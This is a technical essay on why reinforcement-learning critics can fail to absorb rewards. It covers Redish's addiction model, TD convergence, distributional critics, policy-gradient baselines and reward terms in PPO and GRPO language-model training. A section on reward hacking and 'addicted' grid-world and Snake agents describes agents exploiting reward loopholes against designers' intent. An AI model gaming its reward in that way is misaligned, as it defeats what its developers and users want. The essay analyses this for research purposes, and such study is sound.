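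Redish's drug escapes this result because it doesn't act like a reward with a maximum size. Leaving aside his discounting of r, his equation gives the same error as ordinary learning from a reward of

r + D + max(0, V(s) − r − γV(s′))

When the drug is worth 1 and nothing follows it, the drug acts like a reward of 3.025 if the animal values the lever at 3, and like a reward of 30.025 if the animal values the lever at 30.

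### What a lasting error requires

Each visit to a state changes its value in the table by η times the error. After N visits at a constant learning rate, therefore,

average error = (V now − V at the start) / ηN

If a state's value V stays between 0 and 10 and the learning rate η is 0.1, the average error over 10,000 visits can't exceed 0.01 in either direction, even if the rewards and the policy keep changing. For the average error to be 0.025, V would have to rise by 25. So a table updated at a constant rate can have a lasting average error only if a value in it grows without limit, as in Redish's model, or if the update leaves out part of the error. A critic that shares values between states can also fail because its errors can cancel overall without cancelling in each state.

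A learning rate that shrinks too fast can also stop learning early. Suppose a state gives a reward of 1, V starts at zero, and the learning rates are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. V then approaches 0.5 instead of 1. The proof excludes such schedules by requiring the learning rates to add up to infinity.

Visiting a state too few times has a similar effect. At η = 0.1, five visits close only 41 per cent of the gap, and the rest remains if the policy then avoids the state. *Self-Imitation Learning* (Oh, Guo and colleagues, 2018) reports an extreme case, in which an agent trained on the Atari game *Venture* never received a positive reward, so its critic had none to learn from. More visits would fix this kind of failure.

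### Situations the critic cannot tell apart

Suppose two rooms give the critic identical input. One always has a reward of 1, the other has none, and the agent visits them equally often. The critic has a single value for both rooms, which settles at 0.5. Its error is then +0.5 on every visit to the rewarded room and −0.5 on every visit to the other. These errors average to zero across the two rooms, but the error in the rewarded room remains, so the critic never absorbs the reward.

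If a single room gives a reward of 1 at random half the time, the critic learns the same value and makes the same errors as it does with the two rooms. Yet here it has absorbed the reward, because nothing predicts the random reward, whereas a better input could distinguish the two rooms. The critic's errors alone are not enough to tell which case applies.

The missing information is often the time remaining. Many simulated control tasks stop after a fixed number of steps without telling the agent how many are left. With a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, an agent that will survive for all 1,000 steps should value its position at about 100 at the start and 1 on the last step. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) found that a standard critic on a pole-balancing task learned one constant value. When they added the remaining time to the input as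 a single number, the critic learned the decline accurately.

Such errors can spread from state to state, because the critic learns each state's value partly from the value of the next. Pardo and colleagues also built a grid in which an agent could make only three moves, each with a reward of -1, and one goal gave a reward of 50. By their equation, an agent that doesn't know how many moves it has left will value a cell four moves from that goal at about 12, even though it can't get there in time. Learning from complete episodes avoids this particular problem. Allen, Kirtland and colleagues proved in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (2024) that the two ways of learning give the same values whenever the input identifies the state, and almost always give different values in a broad class of environments where it doesn't.

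Memory can sometimes provide information that is missing from the current input. In one of Allen and colleagues' examples, a colour at the start of a corridor indicates which way the agent should turn at the end. A critic without memory predicts that going up will succeed half the time, whatever the colour was, while one that remembers the colour can predict the outcome exactly. But if sensor noise has destroyed the information, memory may not recover it. Someone who knows the true state would then measure a lasting error that no critic limited to the agent's sensors could remove.

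### What the features can single out

Most critics have to cover too many states to store a separate value for each one in a table. A linear critic instead represents each state s by a list of numbers x(s), called *features*, and learns a weight for each feature, so that V(s) = w·x(s). At each step, the weights change by ηδx(s). The last layer of a neural network works the same way, although the earlier layers keep changing the features.

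Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Almost Sure Convergence of Linear Temporal Difference Learning with Arbitrary Features*, write the average direction of learning as Aw + b, where

A = E[x(s)(γx(s′) − x(s))ᵀ] and b = E[x(s)r]

E stands for an average over the states the policy visits. Learning settles where Aw + b = 0, which is called the TD fixed point. Taking out the common factor x(s) gives

E[x(s)(r + γw·x(s′) − w·x(s))] = E[x(s)δ] = 0

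So at the fixed point, the error multiplied by any feature averages zero. *Stochastic Approximation Beyond Gradient for Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (2023) expresses the same result geometrically, with the average error in each state at right angles to the features. If one feature is a constant 1, as is usual, the error also averages zero, so it is uncorrelated with every feature.

The same is true of any weighted sum of features. If some weighted sum equals 1 in the states where a channel can give reward and 0 everywhere else, the error averages zero in those states and the critic absorbs the channel. If no such sum exists, the critic is not guaranteed to absorb it.

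For example, suppose an agent starts each episode at position 0, 1 or 2 in a corridor, with equal probability, and the episode ends after one step. The critic has two features, a constant and the position. The table shows what the critic converges to if only the middle position gives a reward of 1, and if only position 2 does.

| Position | Prediction, middle pays | Error, middle pays | Prediction, position 2 pays | Error, position 2 pays |
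|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | −0.33 | −0.17 | +0.17 |
| 1 | 0.33 | +0.67 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| 2 | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0.83 | +0.17 |

In both cases the errors add up to zero and are uncorrelated with position, but the critic absorbs neither reward. It does much worse with the middle reward because a straight line can't rise and then fall. A third feature that marks the middle position would remove every error in the table.

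Redundant features do no harm. Wang and Zhang proved that with such features the weights may settle at many different points, but all of them give the same values. Deep networks can learn new features, so in practice missing input is probably harder to overcome than a missing feature.

### Returns beyond the critic's range

Some critics, called *distributional* critics, predict a probability for each of several possible returns, where a *return* is the total discounted reward from a state onwards. The possible returns are usually a fixed set of values. C51, a well-known example, moves any return outside the range of these values to the nearest end, then trains the critic to match the moved return (Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues, 2018, *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning*).

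If the row stops at 10 and a state always returns 12, the critic learns to predict 10 with certainty. Its prediction matches the moved target, so its training loss can fall to zero even though the real error is +2 on every visit. An engineer who watched only the loss would think the critic was fully trained.

This can happen even when the correct value is below the cap. If the return is 12 half the time and 6 otherwise, the correct value is 9, but the critic learns 8 because it counts the 12 as 10. *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows that the algorithm preserves the average when all the returns lie within the range. In earlier states, the critic's prediction error can be zero even though its value is wrong. With γ = 0.9, the state before the one that returns 12 should be worth 10.8, but the critic predicts 9, and its prediction error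 is 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0.

A newer type of critic, HL-Gauss, replaces each target with a bell curve, cuts off the part outside the critic's range and rescales the rest. *Learning the Supports for Categorical Critic in Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Osa and Harada, 2026) calls the resulting shift *truncation bias*. With a standard deviation of 1 and a cap of 10, a target of 12 becomes about 9.6. Even a target of 10 becomes about 9.2, so this critic underestimates returns just inside its range.

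A wider range would solve the problem of the cap but make the predictions coarser. C51 has 51 values, which are 0.2 apart on a range from 0 to 10 but 20 apart on a range from 0 to 1,000. Chang and colleagues argue that no fixed range suits a whole training run, because an untrained policy and a good one can earn very different returns. Their method, which learns the range during training, matched a fixed range on most control tasks and did better on several, especially those with humanoid bodies.

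Other designers set the range by hand or rescale the rewards. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) chose both ends of the range by hand for *FastTD3*, a fast method for training humanoid robots, and did not find them particularly hard to tune. In *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) divide every reward by a number that grows with the largest return so far. If the cap is 10 and the largest return is 12, they divide by at least 1.2, which brings the return back within range.

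Clipping an ordinary critic's output can cause the opposite error. Suppose the limit is 10, the network's raw output is 13 and the correct value is 6. The clipped prediction is 10, which is too high, but small changes in the raw output don't change it, so training can't correct the error. To avoid this, *Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) clips only the separate copy of the critic that supplies the targets. It also ignores rare, very large rewards when it estimates the limits, which makes training more stable but could leave a channel with such rewards outside the limits.

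One advantage of a cap is that it prevents values from growing without bound, as *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) notes. In Redish's model, a cap would keep the drug's value from growing indefinitely, but the error would remain.

### Rewards that keep changing

A critic lags behind a reward that changes during learning. If the reward rises by c on every visit, the lag of a tabular critic with learning rate η settles at c/η, which is 0.01 for c = 0.001 and η = 0.1. A bounded reward can't rise forever, so this lag is temporary. A changing policy also causes lag, because states become worth more as the agent gets better at using them.

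Novelty bonuses, which pay an agent for exploring, change by design. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) notes that they almost always depend on more than the current state, and often on the agent's entire training history. Oh and colleagues used the simple bonus β/√N, where N is the number of visits to the state and β scales the bonus. With β = 1, the bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.1 on the hundredth and 0.01 on the ten-thousandth.

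If this bonus is the only reward, a tabular critic with η = 0.1 absorbs it with a slight lag. The critic underestimates the bonus for eleven visits and overestimates it from then on, but the error is only about −0.006 by the hundredth visit and keeps shrinking.

The "noisy TV" problem looks like a counterexample. Some bonuses reward an agent whenever its *world model*, a network that predicts the agent's next observation, is wrong. The model can never learn to predict random static on a television, so the agent may keep watching it. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) recreates the problem in a 30-by-30 grid where half the cells show unpredictable pixels. According to *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), robust exploration around such distractions is still an open problem.

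But the world model fails here, and the critic can work perfectly. The world model's error serves as the reward, and if it averages 0.5 per step, a critic with γ = 0.9 will learn a value of 5 for watching the television. The critic's own error then averages zero. The agent keeps watching because the critic has correctly learned that watching brings reward.

Whether a bonus fades depends on what it measures. *Curiosity-Critic* tests two versions of a novelty bonus, one based on the agent's position and the other on the pixels. Positions repeat, so their novelty can wear off even in the noisy half of the grid, but the static there never repeats, so the pixels stay novel. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* instead rewards the agent for improvements in its world model. Watching static doesn't improve the model, so the bonus for it should fall to zero, and the critic's prediction should fall with it.

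### Learning only from good surprises

Oh and colleagues' main method, self-imitation learning, stores past episodes and trains on those that went better than the critic predicted. For a return R and a prediction V, the critic's loss is ½max(R − V, 0)², so a return below V has no effect.

Learning only from results that are better than expected is reasonable in a predictable environment, because one good result proves that the agent can get at least that much. In a random environment it makes the critic too optimistic. For example, a state that gives a reward of 1 half the time ends up with a value of 1. A missing dopamine pause would inflate a rat's values in the same way.

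But the bias is limited, because V can't rise above the best return in the agent's memory. The method adds nothing like Redish's D, so the value doesn't grow without bound.

Self-imitation learning runs alongside ordinary updates, which reduce the bias further. If the one-sided updates are k times as strong as the ordinary ones, and the reward of 1 arrives with probability p, the critic settles at

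V = p(1 + k)/(1 + kp)

For p = 0.5, that is 0.67 when the two are equally strong and 0.52 when k = 0.1. In their Atari experiments, Oh and colleagues gave the one-sided value loss a weight of only 0.01, so the bias was probably small. Adding self-imitation raised the median score on 49 games from 96 to 139 per cent of human performance.

### Signals added after the subtraction

The prediction error usually trains both the critic and the policy. But some algorithms add a further signal, u, to the policy's update alone, which then becomes

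[r + γV(s′) − V(s)] + u

The critic learns to make the part in brackets average zero, which leaves u. If the environment's reward is 1 and u is 0.2, the critic settles at 1, which is correct for its target. The policy still receives the extra 0.2, however long training lasts. A larger network or a better input wouldn't help, because the critic's target doesn't contain u.

Advantage actor-critic (A2C), the algorithm to which Oh and colleagues added self-imitation, has a signal of this kind, an *entropy bonus* that encourages the policy to keep its choices varied. The bonus appears in the policy's loss, but the critic learns only from the environment's rewards. The effect of such a signal on behaviour depends on whether it favours some actions over others.

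The designer can put the same bonus inside the critic's target. Soft actor-critic (SAC), the algorithm Lee and colleagues built their method on, includes the entropy of future choices in the target, so its critic learns to predict that part of the bonus. The entropy of the current choice goes straight into the policy's loss and is not part of the critic's prediction.

Shizgal and colleagues' anatomical argument about dopamine also depends on where a signal enters. But D in Redish's model trains the value as well, whereas the critic doesn't absorb u because its update leaves u out, so u can't make the value grow without bound.

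### When the network stops learning

A critic can also fail because its network has lost the ability to change. *AltNet* (2025) defines this *loss of plasticity* as a network no longer improving as effectively as a freshly initialised one would. The precise cause of this loss is unknown.

Loss of plasticity could make a critic give too much weight to its early experience. Suppose a reward of 1 comes half the time, but by luck it came on seven of the first ten visits. A critic that froze at that point would predict 0.7 and have an average error of −0.2 from then on. A new critic with the same inputs could learn the correct value, so the error comes from the network's training history rather than the reward.

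Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, looked for such effects by training SAC agents for a million steps on three simulated movement tasks, with random noise in the agents' observations or actions. To measure plasticity, they added random offsets to a network's outputs and checked how much of the difference the network could learn in a fixed number of steps. As remedies, they tried resetting the networks every 200,000 steps and adding layer normalisation, which keeps a network's internal signals at a steady scale.

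Resets helped on the two harder tasks, and their advantage grew as the observations became noisier. This fits the idea that plasticity loss gives early samples too much influence, although Bordne and Biedenkapp did not test that mechanism directly. On the humanoid task, however, all the methods scored about the same at the highest noise level. On easier tasks, noise could help preserve plasticity rather than reduce it.

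In the most difficult settings, the main problem was instead that the predicted values grew out of control. This can happen even when the critic receives no reward. Suppose one state leads to another, and the critic has a single feature that equals 1 in the first state and 2 in the second. With weight w, it predicts values of w and 2w. If training updates only the first state, with γ = 0.9, the error is 0.9 × 2w − w = 0.8w. At η = 0.1, each update raises w by 8 per cent, and a hundred updates multiply it by about 2,200.

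This is the closest an ordinary critic comes to Redish's runaway value, but it isn't specific to any reward channel. The value grows because training never corrects the second state. Wang and Zhang's proof rules this out by requiring the critic to learn from states as often as the policy visits them. Algorithms that learn from stored or otherwise unrepresentative experience don't have that guarantee.

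### Which failures are permanent?

In the table below, "permanent" means that no critic could remove the error while the signal and the available information stay the same. "Until the design changes" means that more training of the same kind won't help, but a different critic or training method would.

| Cause | How long the error lasts | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Signal added after the subtraction | Permanent | Putting the signal into the critic's target |
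| Reward that always exceeds the prediction, as in Redish's model | Permanent | Removing the floor |
| Information that the agent's sensors can't recover | Permanent | Better sensors |
| Available information missing from the input | Until the design changes | Adding it, or adding memory |
| Features that can't single out the paying states | Until the design changes | More features |
| Returns outside the critic's range | Until the design changes | A wider or learned range, or smaller rewards |
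| Learning only from positive errors | Until the design changes | Ordinary updates in place of one-sided ones |
| Learning rate that shrinks too fast | Until the design changes | A slower schedule |
| Loss of plasticity | Until the design changes | Possibly resets |
| Values that grow out of control | Until the design changes | Training on states as often as the policy visits them |
| Few visits, a changing policy or a fading bonus | Merely slow | More training, if the visits continue and the policy settles |

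## What would a persistent error do to behaviour?

Learners with the same persistent error can behave quite differently, because they use the value function in different ways. Some choose actions by comparing their values. Others choose actions with a separate policy and use the value function only to judge how well an action turned out.

Redish's simulated learner is of the first kind, and its choices shifted gradually because it chose options in proportion to their values. Many artificial learners instead take the option with the highest value, apart from a few random choices. In those learners, the same error would have almost no visible effect for a long time and then change behaviour suddenly. Suppose the drug is worth 1, the alternative is worth 2, and the learner picks at random on one choice in ten. It then takes the drug on one choice in twenty. The drug's value rises by 0.0025 per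 receipt, so it takes 400 receipts to catch up, or about 8,000 choices. Watching the learner for only the first 7,000 choices would not reveal the error. Once the drug's value has overtaken the alternative's, the learner takes the drug 19 times in 20, and it doesn't switch back as long as it receives the drug every time it chooses it.

For this kind of learner, a smaller error only means a longer wait. A learner with a separate policy is harder to corrupt.

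### Why a wrong baseline averages out

A *policy-gradient* algorithm adjusts the parameters θ of the policy directly. After action a in state s, it changes θ by

η(G − b)∇log π(a|s)

G is the return that followed, b is the baseline, and ∇log π(a|s) is the direction that makes the action more likely. Averaged over the actions the policy might have chosen, the baseline's part of this update is proportional to

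Σ π(a|s) b ∇log π(a|s) = b Σ ∇π(a|s) = b∇1 = 0

The first step holds because π∇log π equals ∇π. The second holds because the probabilities add up to 1 for every θ, so the gradient of their sum is zero. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the proof in this form. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, proved a more general version, in which the baseline can depend on anything that happened before the action. For a language model, the baseline may depend on the prompt but not on the answer, as *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) states.

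The proof does not require the baseline b to be correct. Suppose the returns from a state average 1 and the critic predicts 3.4, the value that Redish's drug reached after 1,000 receipts. Every advantage computed there is then 2.4 too low, but the average update is the same as with a perfect critic.

The proof requires the actions to come from the current policy. Suppose the policy picks the first of two actions with probability 0.9, but the data come from an older version that picked it half the time. For the parameter that favours the first action, ∇log π is 0.1 when the first action was taken and −0.9 when the second was. These values average −0.4 over the old data, so an error in the baseline changes the average policy update. Weighting each sample by the ratio of its new probability to its old one brings the average back to zero. Without that correction, the baseline matters. For one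 family of methods that learn from another policy's data, *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that the baseline must take one particular value at the best policy.

### How bootstrapping lets the error in

The proof also requires G to be the full return. Many algorithms use only part of the observed return and estimate the rest with the critic's prediction, which is called *bootstrapping*. The one-step version of the advantage is r + γV(s′) − V(s). An error in V(s) still cancels because it is the same for every action taken in s, but an error in V(s′) doesn't, because the action helps to determine s′.

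Suppose one action leads to room X, which gives a reward of 1, and another leads to room Y, which gives a reward of 2. If the critic wrongly estimates the value of X as 4, the one-step advantage is 2 higher for the action that leads to X.

Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), introduced by Schulman and colleagues, blends returns of different lengths. The parameter λ sets the blend, from 0 for one-step returns to 1 for full returns. Errors in the critic bias the average update unless λ = 1. In the example, with γ = 1, the error at X is multiplied by 1 − λ. At the common setting of λ = 0.95, the overestimate of 3 shrinks to 0.15, and the policy still learns to prefer Y. The critic would have to overvalue X by more than 20 to reverse the preference. A value that grew at the rate of Redish's drug would reach that level of error after 8,000 visits, so a value that kept growing without limit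 would eventually make this learner prefer X too.

A milder critic error has already changed how a language model behaves. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a model to solve competition mathematics with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. They followed common practice and started the critic as a copy of a reward model. Reward models learn to score finished answers, and this one gave unfinished answers low scores, especially near the beginning. The predicted value therefore rose as an answer went on, and each rise counted as a positive advantage for the text before it, so the earliest words gained most. The model began writing shorter answers and solved fewer problems, although the reward came from a rule-based checker with no obvious bias towards short answers.

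Yuan and colleagues first trained the critic on answers from a fixed model. During the main training, they used λ = 1 for the critic's targets and kept a lower λ for the policy. The score on a set of olympiad-style problems rose from 5.6 to 49.0. The error was therefore not permanent, but it shows that a wrong critic can change behaviour even when the reward is correct. Their claim that an arbitrary value function adds no bias to the policy's update is too strong, because their derivation removes only V(s) and leaves the critic's later predictions in place.

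### A bonus on one action

Now suppose the algorithm adds a reward after subtracting the baseline, so the critic never absorbs it. A softmax policy chooses between actions A and B, picking A with probability π = 1/(1 + e^−θ). The gradient of the chosen action's log-probability with respect to θ is 1 − π for A and −π for B. Both actions earn the same reward, except that A also gets a bonus c.

| Where the bonus enters | Advantage of A | Advantage of B | Average change in θ, divided by η |
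|---|---|---|---|
| In the reward, so the critic absorbs it | c(1 − π) | −cπ | cπ(1 − π)² + cπ²(1 − π) = cπ(1 − π) |
| After the baseline, so the critic never sees it | c | 0 | cπ(1 − π) |

The average change is the same, and *Small steps no more* (2025) derives the same expression for an ordinary difference in reward between two actions. So in a one-step problem, whether the critic has absorbed the bonus does not affect the average direction of learning.

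If B earns g more than A in ordinary reward, the average change becomes (c − g)π(1 − π) in both cases. If the bonus is smaller than g, training favours B, however long it lasts. In Redish's model, by contrast, a D of 0.025 eventually outweighs any fixed alternative, because the value function accumulates it.

The policy also responds less and less to the bonus. With c = 0.2 and η = 0.1, a policy that follows the average update takes about 660 updates to go from π = 0.5 to 0.9, about 5,400 to reach 0.99 and about 51,000 to reach 0.999. When the bonus enters after the baseline, the advantage of A stays at 0.2 throughout, but picking A hardly changes θ once the policy nearly always picks it.

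### When earlier actions matter

The two kinds of bonus lead to different behaviour when the agent has to do something first to reach the bonus. Suppose the agent stands at the door of a room. Pressing a button inside gives a bonus of 1, and walking past the door earns an ordinary reward of 0.5. If the bonus is part of the reward, going in is worth up to 1, and the agent learns to go in. If the algorithm adds the bonus only to the advantage of pressing the button, going in appears to earn nothing, and the agent learns to walk past, even though it would still press the button every time if someone put it in the room.

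| Where the extra signal enters | Inside the room | At the door |
|---|---|---|
| The reward | Presses the button | Goes in if the bonus is larger than the alternative |
| The policy's update only | Presses the button | Ignores the bonus |
| The value's error, as in Redish's model | Presses the button | Eventually goes in, however good the alternative |

So this sort of unabsorbed bonus produces a habit but no seeking. It resembles addiction poorly, because people with addictions go to great lengths to get the drug.

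An intermediate case arises if designers add the bonus to δ before GAE sums the errors. With γ = 1, an action k steps earlier then receives λ^k of the bonus. At λ = 0.95, a bonus of 1 would outweigh an immediate reward of 0.5 for actions up to 13 steps earlier.

### Baselines that are too low

Instead of making the average update, a real algorithm samples some actions, updates the policy on those results, and then samples from the changed policy. If the baseline lies below every possible reward, every sampled action has a positive advantage. The update therefore makes every sampled action, including bad ones, more likely to be sampled again.

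Adding a bonus of u to every action after the baseline is subtracted is equivalent to using a baseline that is u too low. The bonus favours no action and leaves the average update unchanged, but it can make the policy settle early. A runaway value estimate has the opposite effect when it is used only as a baseline. Nearly every action then scores below the baseline, so the policy keeps moving away from whatever it has just done.

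Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, called early settling *committal* behaviour and showed that noise doesn't explain it. They compared two baselines at equal distances above and below the one that minimises noise, so both produced the same noise. The policy chose among three actions worth 1, 0.7 and 0, and began with less than a 1 per cent chance of picking the best. Some of the 15 runs with the lower baseline settled on the action worth 0.7, while every run with the higher baseline found the best action.

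In a simpler test with two actions worth 1 and 0, they fixed the baseline at −1. Depending on the step size, 5, 14 or 22 of 100 runs got stuck on the action worth 0. They also tried a grid of four rooms with goals worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1, where the agent with the lowest baseline ended up reaching no goal within the time limit.

These experiments used *natural* policy gradient, which here divides each update by the probability of the sampled action. Chung and colleagues proved that this algorithm can repeat the wrong action forever when the baseline is too low. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) later proved that subtracting the state's true value prevents this, given suitable step sizes. This baseline works by making the updates less aggressive, since their noise is unbounded with or without it.

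Ordinary policy gradient doesn't have a permanent trap of this kind. *Small steps no more* proves that, in a one-step problem where no two actions have the same average reward, it eventually reaches the best action at any constant learning rate without a baseline. The result also covers a constant baseline, which only shifts all the rewards by the same amount. But reaching the best action can take a long time, and Chung and colleagues found that ordinary policy gradient could also stay near a bad policy in practice when the baseline was negative.

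The choice of optimiser matters too. *Zero Collapse* (2026) studies tasks where the return drops abruptly to zero past a threshold. With plain gradient updates, training without a baseline repeatedly lost the high reward. The baseline made much less difference when step sizes were adaptive.

The best evidence that a lasting critic error matters in larger systems comes from *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026). They trained one policy on many variants of a task with a critic that couldn't tell the variants apart, much like the two identical-looking rooms discussed earlier. In their smallest example, the better action earns 1 and the worse action 0.9 in an easy variant, while in a hard variant they earn 0.2 and 0. As the policy improves, the shared value approaches 0.6. The worse action in the easy variant then has an advantage of +0.3, and the better action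 in the hard variant has an advantage of −0.4. Liu and colleagues proved that, in a one-step model with the exact shared average as its baseline, the policy still reaches the best action but never stops taking backward steps along the way.

Their remedy was to give the critic, but not the policy, the identity of the current variant. Across the 16 video games of the Procgen benchmark, this raised the average normalised score on unseen levels by 40.8 per cent. On a walking task, the score rose from 90.7 to 190.4, and a shared critic about five times larger did not close the gap. In a pole-balancing control where the two variants were identical, the extra information gave no systematic benefit, as expected if the mismatch was the problem.

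However, all of these experiments used PPO with GAE, so the gain may come partly from less biased advantages, not only from better-placed individual updates.

### Reward hacking is a different problem

In *reward hacking*, an agent exploits a flaw in its reward and scores well without doing what its designer wanted. The critic may be predicting that reward perfectly, but the behaviour can still look like the effect of an unabsorbed reward, because the agent keeps returning to one source of reward and neglects its task.

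Prasad (2026), in *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describes a small, accidental example. To model compulsive checking, Prasad gave agents in a grid world a bonus for returning to a checkpoint, intending a larger bonus to produce more checking. Instead, the agents ignored the bonus below a certain size and looped endlessly above it.

The loop makes sense as a response to the reward. Suppose each return pays 0.1, a round trip takes four steps and γ = 0.99. Looping is then worth 0.1/(1 − 0.99⁴), or about 2.5, while reaching the goal is worth 1. A critic that predicts 2.5 for the loop is right, with an average error of zero, so the agent keeps looping.

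Prasad corrected the reward without changing the learning algorithm. Each further return within an episode gave half as much reward as the one before, which capped the total. Checking then rose gradually with the size of the bonus, and the agents still completed their task at all but the largest bonus.

A better critic would not have helped, and might have made things worse, since less noisy updates can lead an agent to a loophole sooner. Fixing a reward also doesn't help a critic that can't tell two rooms apart. A system can have both problems, for instance if it exploits a flawed reward that its critic also fails to predict.

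### The "addicted" agents

In *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018) built artificial agents that they describe as addicted. The agents played Snake, a game in which a snake grows as it eats and dies if it hits a wall or itself. Ordinary seeds gave a reward of 20 and lengthened the snake by one cell. The researchers added a "drug" that gave k times as much reward and lengthened the snake by u cells, which made the rest of the game harder.

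They present this as an extension of Redish's model and describe his uncancelled error in detail, but their own agents don't have that error. The drug gives an ordinary reward in *Q-learning*, a standard method that learns a value for each action in each state. The update has no D term and no floor under the error, so with enough experience the agent would absorb the drug's reward completely.

The agents' behaviour was only weakly addictive. Agents trained with the drug scored worse than agents in a game where it did nothing, but they ate only slightly more drugs than seeds, and the difference was not significant. Behzadan and colleagues suggest that the agents had settled on a mediocre policy, which more exploration might fix. A snake that grows faster also has less room to move, which could explain the lower scores without addiction.

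The strongest setting also fell far short of the condition they derived for addiction. That condition requires (k − 1)/γ to exceed the number of cells the snake has left to fill, which was 60 on their 8-by-8 board. With γ = 0.9, k has to be above 55, but they used 6. A second condition requires u to be larger than k. To meet both, a single dose of the drug would have to fill nearly the whole board.

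At the discount factor they used, eating the drug may have been the choice that maximised discounted reward. The drug gave a reward of 120 at once and added eight cells. Eight seeds add the same length and give 160 in total, but their discounted value is only about 48, even if the snake eats the first at once and another every five moves. An earlier proposal by the same group, *A Psychopathological Approach to Safety Engineering in AI and AGI* (2018), describes addiction as repeated high rewards from policies that conflict with the agent's long-term objectives. The Snake experiment fits that description, but most reward hacking does too.

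Prasad's agents show a much clearer effect. They could stand on a "drug" tile that kept giving a small bonus, or walk to a goal that gave a reward once. At the four bonus sizes, they spent 2, 0, 50 and 76 per cent of their time on the tile, and past the threshold they stopped going to the goal entirely. Prasad also cites Redish as the basis for this design, because the bonus never wears off. But a critic can still learn to predict such a bonus, as it can with the noisy television.

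The behaviour stopped when Prasad removed the bonus. This doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because the drug's value also falls quickly in Redish's model once the drug stops coming.

Palod, Baths and colleagues (2025), in *Discounting and Drug Seeking in Biological Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, come closer to Redish's model by adding the drug's effect to the prediction error. Their agent chooses between food worth 15 and a drug worth 15 that is followed by a punishment of 10. The drug also adds 3 to the error. Agents that discounted the future more steeply sought the drug more, at every level of a hierarchy like Keramati and Gutkin's. But Palod and colleagues also leave out Redish's max, so their agent eventually absorbs the drug's effect.

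A fair test would compare the error floor with the obvious alternative, a large reward that the critic absorbs. Such tests are rare in this field. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, reviewed 43 studies that apply psychiatric terms to machines or induce comparable states in them. Only three tested a psychiatric theory against its rivals, and none was conclusive. For addiction, such a test would be easy to run. One group of agents would receive a drug with R = 1 and an error floor of 0.025, and another would receive an ordinary reward of 1.025. If both groups chose actions by their learned values, only the first should keep shifting towards the drug after receiving it thousands of times. If both groups instead used a separate policy trained on full returns, and the floor affected only the critic, they should learn the same preference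 on average.

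## Which rewards in language-model training could escape the baseline?

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself. The reward usually comes once, when the answer is finished.

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), that reward comes from a reward model. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to give higher scores to the ones they prefer. For tasks such as mathematics and programming, a checker can supply the reward instead, giving 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With this reward and γ = 1, the value of an unfinished answer is the probability that the model will complete it correctly.

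PPO trains a critic alongside the policy. The critic is usually a second language model whose output layer produces a single number. In each round, the policy writes a batch of answers, the reward model or checker scores them, and the critic predicts a value after every token. GAE turns the rewards and predictions into an advantage for each token. PPO then trains the critic towards the returns and updates the policy, limiting how far each token's probability can usefully move in one round. With λ = 1, the advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction.

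Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no critic. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and gives answer i the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + ε)

Every token in the answer receives this advantage. The tiny constant ε only prevents division by zero. Since the formula subtracts the group's mean, the advantages for each prompt add up to zero from the first batch onwards, whatever the rewards contain.

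But GRPO doesn't learn a value function. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, and a good first step raises its chance to 0.9. GRPO's baseline stays at about 0.5 for the whole answer, so the average error after that step is +0.4, even before GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With a perfect critic, the average error would be zero. By the definition of absorption, then, GRPO absorbs a reward at the prompt but not in the middle of an answer.

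### Where each signal enters

Designers often combine the main reward with several other terms. The table shows where each one usually enters.

| Signal | In PPO | In GRPO | Can the baseline cancel it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model score or checker result | Reward | Reward | Yes |
| Format and length terms | Reward | Reward | Yes |
| Penalty for drifting from the reference model | Reward | Loss | Only when it is in the reward |
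| Entropy bonus | Loss | Loss | No |
| Entropy term added to the advantage | Advantage | Advantage | No |

The main score is the easiest reward for the baseline to absorb, because both the critic's target and the group's mean include it. It also has a limited range. *VAPO* (2025), a PPO variant from ByteDance, contrasts reward models that give scores from about −4 to 4 with checkers that give only 0 or 1. A critic can still predict such a score badly, but the reward itself does not impose a minimum error.

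A format term typically rewards putting the answer in a required template. Once the model always does so, a critic can predict this reward exactly, and all answers in a GRPO group receive the same format reward, which leaves nothing to learn from. Length terms vary more. *AutoRule* (2025) subtracts ½(length/300) − ½ from the reward, where 300 is the target length. An answer of length 600 loses 0.5, while one of 150 gains 0.25. A critic can use the answer's length so far, but can only estimate how much is still to come. GRPO cancels any penalty shared by the whole group, so the length penalty has no effect if all the answers have length 600.

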